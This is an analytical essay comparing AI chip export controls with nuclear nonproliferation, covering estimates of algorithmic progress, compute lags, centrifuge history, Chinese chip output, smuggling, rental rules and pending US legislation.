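Progress in algorithms is much harder to measure. The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. They used the effect of the date to estimate how much less compute a later model needed for the same error. Their best estimate is that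 the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to progress of about twofold to sixfold a year.

From 2014 to 2023, this rate would compound to a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and his co-authors warn that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. They attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to compute and the rest to algorithms, so a developer that had stopped adding chips in 2014 would have missed most of that improvement.

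A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they compared models that Meta had built with the same methods at different sizes. They found an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of:

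e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this figure runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. The estimate rests on three families of four Llama models each. The first two families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold. Ho and his co-authors distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

The two studies also measure different things. The 2024 study covers only the initial training on text, while the 2025 study uses benchmark scores, which also reflect later training. Reasoning models score higher partly because they use more compute when they answer. The formula counts only training compute, so it may attribute some of the gain from that extra compute to better algorithms.

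Two other figures are closer to the lower estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the total from the gains from individual inventions and reached 2.1-fold a year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, which works out to about 2.5-fold a year.

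| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× (2 to 6) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Sum of individual inventions, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | About 6× (1 to 50) |

Threefold is a reasonable central estimate for the initial training of language models. Sixfold may be more accurate for what users see, but the exact number is very uncertain.

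### What a shortage of chips costs in time

These rates can be used to convert a shortage of chips or ideas into a delay. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year.

Suppose a rival learns every idea immediately but always has a tenth of the leader's compute. Its lag is the time the leader's effective compute takes to grow tenfold:

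15^lag = 10, so lag = ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

Now suppose the rival has as much compute as the leader, but its ideas are a year old. Its methods are then a third as efficient:

15^lag = 3, so lag = ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years, or about 5 months

A rival might instead want to match one past model and not care what the leader does next. If it has a tenth of the compute that model took and gets no more chips, it has to wait until better algorithms make up the difference:

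3^wait = 10, so wait = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

By then the leader would have about 290 times the rival's compute. For a rival with a fixed goal, this gap might not matter.

The answers change with the rate of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with year-old ideas | Wait to match a past model with a tenth of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
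| None | 17 months | None | Forever |
| 3× | 10 months | 5 months | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 8 months | 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50× | 5 months | 9 months | 7 months |

Faster algorithmic progress makes chips less of an obstacle and secrecy more valuable. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, a rival using year-old algorithms would be as far behind as one with a tenth of the compute.

The same method can test the claim that AI needs hardware continuously. Suppose a rival starts level with the leader and keeps learning every new idea, but its supply of chips stops. After a year the leader has five times as much compute:

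15^lag = 5, so lag = ln 5 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.59 years, or about 7 months

After two years the rival is about 14 months behind, and it falls another seven months behind every year after that. At sixfold algorithmic progress, it falls a little under six months further behind each year. By contrast, a country that stopped making plutonium could still build as many bombs as its existing stock allowed.

But this loss comes from the leader's growth, not from any change in the rival's chips, so the rival would lose no ground if the leader also stopped adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues think shortages of power or capital, or slower economic growth, could limit compute in future. In that case, a stockpile of chips would become more like a stockpile of plutonium.

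These calculations assume that both rates stay steady, that gains from compute and algorithms multiply, and that effective training compute alone determines how good a model is. They also assume that a rival trains its own models from scratch. Distillation would shorten the lags, as would putting a larger share of the rival's chips into training. Open-weight models have trailed the leaders by four to ten months. That fits the examples but does little to confirm them, because many combinations of fewer chips and older algorithms would give the same lag.

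### Why finding ideas takes compute

In the examples, a rival either has an idea or lacks it, regardless of how many chips it has. But a rival that can't learn the leader's ideas has to discover them through experiments, which require chips. Barnett found that many innovations needed only a few chips, so a shortage of compute might not slow discovery much. Gundlach et al. give a reason to doubt this for the most important ideas.

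They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained small versions of each and measured how much more compute the LSTM needed to do equally well. It needed about eight times as much to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the amount of compute developers were using in 2023, they estimate that the transformer's advantage had grown to a factor of about 350.

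Most other inventions did not follow this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues removed several later refinements, such as better ways of encoding each word's position in a sentence, from a modern transformer. Each refinement saved less than half of the compute, and the saving was about the same at every size they tested. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

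A developer with little compute therefore gains less from the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues find that, at small scales, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a small group would wait at least five and a half years for a tenfold reduction in compute, rather than two. A national laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose far less of the benefit, because it would still work at a large scale.

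A shortage of compute can also lead researchers to drop a good idea, because a breakthrough like the transformer may look like a modest improvement if they can test it only in small models. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. Their own experiments face the same difficulty. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, so the figure of 350 is a long extrapolation, and better-tuned LSTMs could reduce it.

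### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, and at 0 neither can replace the other at all. Taxis and buses are substitutes, because a city short of one can use more of the other. Buses and drivers are complements, because extra drivers are of little use without buses.

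One common formula for combining compute and researchers, if both count equally, is:

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Consider a rival with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute. Its research effort depends heavily on σ:

| σ | The rival's research effort, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% |
| 1 | 32% |
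| 0 | 10% |

An earlier growth model, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed a σ of 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek each changed their mix of chips and staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing got cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted strongly towards chips, which implies that chips and staff are good substitutes, with a σ of 2.58.

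But researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, and each test has required more compute as those models have rapidly grown. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated σ at about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. In this version, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

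The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio they took from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent far more compute that year on experiments and other research than on final training runs, though the two papers may define these categories differently. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

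How much hardware a rival needs to develop new algorithms probably depends on the idea. A laboratory can test a new optimizer like Muon on small models, so clever researchers can do a lot with few chips. They can do less with an idea whose benefits appear only at a large scale. A rival short of chips would then keep up with small improvements but miss the occasional large one, or recognise it late. It could still copy the large one after somebody published it.

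Compute would matter even more if AI systems did the research, as Scher points out. Whitfill and Wu express the number of AI researchers a company could run as:

copies = algorithmic quality × inference compute ÷ compute needed per copy

If AI systems do the research, a rival would need chips to run them as well as their experiments. However, if these AI researchers were good enough, progress could speed up without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and estimate that it would begin if each one-point rise on Epoch's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough figure for recent progress is 9 percent, though it seems to be rising.

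If AI research passed that point, a rival with a fixed stock of chips could keep making faster progress, and cutting off its supply would achieve less. This is less likely if experiments are a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that possibility but leaves it out of its model, so even recent theory doesn't settle the question.

### Needing compute and needing new chips

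AI needs hardware continuously because every answer takes compute, but the same chips can be reused, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. A rival that already has enough chips to run its model can keep running it at the same rate until they wear out. Better inference methods may even let it serve more users with the same hardware.

The rival can't expand without more chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on, since a large number of AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce. On this view, two countries with identical models could be very unequal in power if one had far more chips. Needing more chips to expand also makes AI more like nuclear weapons than the usual contrast suggests, because a country that wants ten times as many bombs needs roughly ten times as much fissile material.

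Continuous access to new chips matters most to a developer that wants to train better models or serve many more users. A small intelligence unit that wants to run one model for its own purposes needs new hardware only every several years.

### Weights last, and warheads need upkeep

Trained weights are the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI needs hardware continuously. A developer pays for the training once, and the resulting file is easy to copy and doesn't decay. Someone who steals or downloads a model that can already do what they want doesn't need any later advances.

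Warheads need regular upkeep because some of their materials decay. Many modern designs use a few grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to get a larger explosion from the same plutonium. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a warhead loses about 5.5 percent of its supply each year and technicians have to replace it regularly. The plutonium bombs of 1945 had no tritium, but the device that started their chain reaction relied on polonium-210, which has a half-life of 138 days. Weapons programs also have to maintain their skills. The United States struggled to resume making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, because it had lost much of the expertise after production stopped.

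A nuclear arsenal needs little upkeep compared with what an AI developer needs to stay at the frontier. The United States made no new tritium for its weapons from 1988 until 2003. It recycled tritium from retired warheads and remained a nuclear superpower. No AI company could go 15 years without new chips and still compete with the leaders. A country with only a few warheads and no retired ones to recycle would find a long break in tritium production harder, but it could choose a simple design that needs no tritium.

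Old weights can also lose value because the world around them changes. If defenders use newer models to find and fix the flaws in their software, a two-year-old model will find fewer flaws to exploit. How quickly this happens depends on how fast people install the fixes. The weights of an old model that could help someone make a biological weapon would keep their value longer, rather like a significant quantity of plutonium, because vaccines and better ventilation take much longer to spread than software updates.

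As Toner argues, the threshold for such a model falls over time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls eightfold in 1.9 years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is not falling at anything like that rate, even if NRDC is right that the IAEA's figures are eight times too high.

### How much depends on what the rival wants

Some of the apparent difference between bombs and AI arises because people usually compare a country that wants its first bomb with a company that wants the best model in the world. After their first bombs, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, and each ran reactors and enrichment plants for decades to avoid falling behind. Anyone trying to stay ahead of a serious competitor in either field needs hardware continuously.

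A country could stop competing in the nuclear arms race and still be fairly safe. China kept only a few hundred warheads for decades, far fewer than either superpower, and still expected them to deter an attack. It is unclear whether a country with a modest number of chips and a two-year-old model could protect itself in a similar way. If it could, its leaders might not worry much about falling seven months further behind each year, but that delay would matter a great deal if the best AI let its owner disable a rival's weapons or economy.

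The difference also affects what happens when controls fail. If a rival obtains a large shipment of chips despite the controls, it gains ground, but its advantage fades if the government then restores the controls and the leader adds newer and larger clusters. A government that loses track of 8 kilograms of plutonium cannot count on having time to repair the mistake. A failure of chip controls is therefore easier to recover from, unless the rival uses the chips to train a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, since it can keep and copy that model indefinitely.

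## Whether chips can be denied as weapons hardware was

Hardware denial works only while a rival can neither make the hardware nor get it from someone else. Many countries became able to make their own uranium enrichment equipment once the gas centrifuge replaced the enormous plants of the 1940s. Nobody has yet found a similar shortcut to making advanced chips. But Chinese AI companies don't need one if they can get American chips, which they have bought, smuggled and rented since 2022.

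### How centrifuges weakened nuclear controls

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, which lets engineers draw off the lighter gas separately. Wood and colleagues put its separation factor at 1.2 to 1.5, far higher than that of gaseous diffusion. At 1.2 a step, the 1,250-fold rise from natural to weapons-grade uranium takes:

ln 1,250 ÷ ln 1.2 ≈ 39 steps

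Gaseous diffusion needs roughly 1,800 steps to do the same. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, describes what this did to the size of a plant, in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025):

| | Oak Ridge gaseous-diffusion plant | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
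| Size | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Power | Nearly three times the electricity of Detroit | One diesel generator |
| Cost | Part of the $1,188 million spent at Oak Ridge | As little as $20 million in 2014 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because Oak Ridge could make much more uranium than the small plant, which would make only enough for one bomb a year. That would still be enough for a country seeking its first bomb.

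A small plant is also easy to hide. Wood and his co-authors note that it uses about as much power per square metre as an ordinary food business, and roughly a sixtieth as much as a gaseous-diffusion plant. So little gas leaks out that instruments cannot detect it from more than a few kilometres away.

Kemp traced the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and drew on formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly any state can build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could withhold. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a review by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that thirteen of the twenty countries built their enrichment plants without outside help and that several others could have. Export controls would therefore not have stopped most of these programs.

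Kemp's explanation, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), is that the technology needed for a bomb has not changed while countries' own industries have improved. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research program remained difficult, and Libya and possibly Iraq failed for that reason.

He therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, such as threats from their neighbours or a desire for status. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Reducing demand would be much harder with chips. Most countries that could make a bomb don't want one, so nuclear controls have had to stop only a few determined buyers. Nearly every large technology company wants more AI chips, mostly for commercial reasons that diplomacy cannot remove.

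Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, takes a more favourable view of the centrifuge's history, calling its spread a success for nonproliferation. His main example is A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to develop its machine, while countries that designed simpler ones themselves took two years on average. Khan's customers also ordered the same distinctive parts, so American and British intelligence could track the shipments, and in 2003 they arranged the interception of a ship carrying parts to Libya.

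This is good evidence that stolen plans can slow a program and that suppliers' records help spies. It is weaker evidence for export controls, because the countries that avoided foreign suppliers were the fastest. But Kemp mainly studied countries that had tried to build centrifuges, so his sample may miss governments that controls discouraged from trying. Jenkins adds that Kemp accepts some benefits of controls, which make countries spend time solving problems for themselves and can keep the best centrifuges out of reach.

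### Why a chip is harder to copy than a centrifuge

A centrifuge built to a 1960s design still makes weapons-grade uranium, so it is just as useful to a country whose engineers took decades to learn how to build it. But an AI laboratory using chips that only matched the best of 2022 would be well behind competitors using the chips of 2026. To catch up, China's chip industry has to improve faster than Nvidia and TSMC do.

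Chipmakers also depend on tools that very few firms sell, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the patterns on the most advanced chips. The United States has worked with the Dutch government since 2019 to keep these machines out of China. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith (2026) calls this the clearest success of export controls. Feith served on the National Security Council under President Trump and supports tighter controls, but few critics dispute this example.

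Having the machines is only part of the task, because making chips takes a great deal of tacit knowledge. An advanced chip goes through roughly a thousand manufacturing steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin it. The share of chips that work at the end, called the yield, depends heavily on small improvements:

99.9 percent success at each step: 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37 percent of chips work

99.99 percent success at each step: 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90 percent of chips work

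Engineers find these improvements by adjusting their own machines over years of production. Even TSMC has struggled to move its skills to another country. It delayed its first Arizona factory by a year because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan.

None of this makes the barrier permanent. In 2023 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced a fairly advanced phone processor for Huawei with older lithography machines by printing each fine pattern in several passes. The extra passes raise costs and the risk of defects. According to press reports in December 2025, former ASML engineers had helped a laboratory in Shenzhen build a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light, but the laboratory had not yet made a working chip with it. Iraq's centrifuge program made progress only after it recruited foreign engineers,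 so controls on machines may also need to cover the people who know how to build and repair them.

China can build chip factories openly, whereas a secret bomb program has to hide its facilities. Finding the factories therefore matters less than whether foreign suppliers will keep them running. Feith regards this continued supply as the largest gap in the controls, because Japanese and Dutch firms still sell China many other chipmaking tools, along with parts and servicing.

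### What China can make for itself

So far, Chinese AI chips have not followed the pattern of the centrifuge. Feith told the committee that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trails Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022.

Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make vary much more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours controls, expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and American companies' output to equal 6.89 million. Chris McGuire, a former American official, deliberately assumed a high Huawei output of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and found that the gap would still keep widening, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales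 to China*. By contrast, a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that the White House expected "a few million" Huawei chips in 2026.

These figures are easier to compare in the same unit. The last two rows of this table assume that a B300 is worth five to eight Huawei chips, and that "a few million" means three million:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output in B300s | Share of American output |
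|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 | 1 to 2% |
| McGuire's high assumption | 250,000 to 400,000 | 4 to 6% |
| Reported White House estimate | 375,000 to 600,000 | 5 to 9% |

Both sides had reasons to prefer their own numbers. The Institute for Progress was arguing against chip sales to China, and the White House was deciding to allow them. But even by the highest estimate, Huawei's output is less than a tenth of American output. The table leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, which are smaller.

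Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The same letter says White House officials found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which has 384 chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72. The Huawei system also uses far more electricity, but China has plenty, so the number of chips is the tighter limit.

The House Select Committee on China's *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls* (2025) contends that Huawei's flagship AI chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, and that TSMC made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. If so, earlier counts of Huawei's chips overstate what China's factories can make, and even a very large order can get past one of the few companies on which the controls depend.

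### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the controls are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. In response, Nvidia sold China modified versions with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

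In October 2023 the department stopped using connection speed as a test and adopted performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the department also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries, to stop buyers passing chips on to China. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory. In December 2024 the department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says these rules aim to delay China's AI and impair its chip industry, a more modest goal than stopping either.

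The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308. Officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The administration reversed the policy in July. In December, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent fee. His reason, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025), was that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing such sales by default and began judging each application separately.

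On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved exports of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says are linked to China's military, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

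Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that suppliers had delivered none by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Licences often went unused before this, too. When Congress released similar figures in 2023, the department said exporters did not fully use a substantial number of their licences, according to Al Arabiya's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023).

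Going by Feith's figures, the approved chips could have increased China's computing power by more than 40 percent if they had arrived. Those figures imply that China had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so 879,000 H200s would have been worth at least as many H100s.

American restraint does not explain why the H200s did not reach China. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of them, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Feith suggests that Beijing may have wanted its laboratories to use Huawei chips, or that some buyers were waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already getting better chips by other routes. If Beijing did turn away H200s to help Huawei, it accepted weaker AI in the short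 term for a stronger chip industry later. Nobody trying to buy centrifuge parts had a government that turned away legal supplies to protect local manufacturers.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median of about 660,000 would be a third of China's total computing power, according to Feith. The scale is quite uncertain, since the upper figure is more than five times the lower one.

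Prosecutors have found only part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department broke up a $160 million network that used shell companies and false paperwork, according to Forkast. In March 2026 it charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. At a rough price of $25,000 each, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $16 billion, more than six times the alleged Super Micro scheme.

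The smuggling also suggests that Chinese chips are not good enough. *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (Axios, 2026) cites China experts who argue that nobody would smuggle on this scale if Huawei sold comparable chips. This inference is reasonable, but buyers may also want Nvidia's chips because their software already runs on them.

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possibly diverting chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame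 and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence for American technology. This was about two years after the investigation began, and in that time Nvidia had been able to release a new generation of chips.

It is unclear how much of the delay was avoidable. Lau and her co-authors cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents lost the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and the Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials. House Democrats have asked for the records.

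Other gaps came from the rules themselves. Because the administration stopped enforcing one set of rules in 2025 without replacing it, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwell chips until the department issued guidance on 31 May 2026. A separate rule, which took effect in September 2025, extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. The department suspended it for a year in November after trade talks with China, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025). Chip controls have leaked mainly because the supplying country did not enforce its rules or gave them up in exchange for something else, whereas Kemp thought nuclear controls failed because countries no longer needed the suppliers.

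### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia's best chips in another country instead of importing them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was already among the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia was building about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, and that this was as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

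Companies can rent chips remotely, which nobody could do with an enrichment plant. After training a model, they can download the weights, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

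990 × 16 ≈ 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750. Training a model like GPT-4 would take about 39 days on 20,000 H100s, but almost three years on 760. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a large training run, but it easily allows the small experiments behind many of the innovations in Barnett's study.

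The rule counts data centres as one if they share computing work. A company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be useful for experiments or for answering customers but awkward for training one large model. The rule also exempts systems that recommend videos or products, which are a large part of ByteDance's business. An operator could have trouble telling whether a customer is using the chips for recommendations or for something else.

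Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule requires a licence for such rentals and does not ban them outright. Officials will judge each application separately, as they did when they approved 879,000 chips. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A week before the rule took effect, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington acted.

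The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies based in the United States can report on their chips instead. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes two further changes. Chip factories now need a licence to deliver advanced chips to designers the department has not approved, which should make it harder for another shell company to order from TSMC. The department also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which it had never enforced. These changes move American export policy further towards controlling hardware rather than the models made with it.

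### Congress and location tracking

Export rules that one administration writes can disappear under the next, so members of both parties want to put chip controls into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a licensing bill in January 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). By November lawmakers were trying to attach several bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes:

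| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more say over chip exports; a revised text would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China |
| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to track where their AI chips are and report suspected diversion |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips directly |

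The Senate's version of the defence act contains the first three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The White House has suggested changes to two of them but has not endorsed any. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that negotiators were still working on the final text at the end of November, so none of these measures was law by then.

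The MATCH Act may matter most in the long run, because it would restrict China's ability to make chips, but it also depends most on other governments. The Dutch and Japanese would lose sales, and they could reasonably object to that while Washington was approving hundreds of thousands of finished chips for the same customers.

Nvidia has begun to do voluntarily some of what the Chip Security Act would require. On 30 November it said that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to track the location of their chips, according to The Standard. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed location checks as a defence against smuggling, and they should help investigators notice when servers leave Malaysia. But the software does not show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting one without moving it.

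### Whether the controls slowed Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to being trained with less compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said that serving customers took most of its computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

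These statements are fairly good evidence of a shortage, and the technical paper is the most convincing because DeepSeek was explaining a specific weakness to other researchers. They are weaker evidence that export controls caused the shortage. American laboratories also complain about a lack of chips, and Chinese companies have less money to spend on chips. Executives whose companies are behind also have a reason to blame export controls.

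Feith treats the complaints, the smuggling and China's diplomatic protests as signs that the controls work. They do show that the controls impose costs, since buyers would not pay smugglers if they could order from Nvidia. His claim that the controls have not encouraged China to make its own chips is less convincing. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. This shows that Beijing pursues self-reliance anyway, but the controls could still be speeding up that effort in chips.

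The size of the delay is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have done with free access to chips. The gap in production gives one rough check. If Chinese developers had only the 1 to 2 percent of American output that the Institute for Progress attributes to Huawei, and effective compute at the frontier grew fifteenfold a year, they would be this far behind:

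with 2 percent: ln 50 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months

with 1 percent: ln 100 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months

Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have actually trailed by four to ten months. In a letter of 12 November, a group of senators cited estimates of six to nine months for China's leading models. Part of the difference is because no single American laboratory has all of America's chips. Distillation and published methods also help followers. But much of it probably comes from chips that Chinese laboratories bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad.

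This suggests that the controls on chipmaking have worked better than the controls on chips. China cannot yet make enough good chips for its laboratories, so they depend heavily on foreign ones, which the United States has only partly withheld. If it enforces the November rule strictly, Chinese laboratories should fall further behind during 2027. If they don't, either they have found other supplies or computing power matters less than the advocates of chip controls believe.
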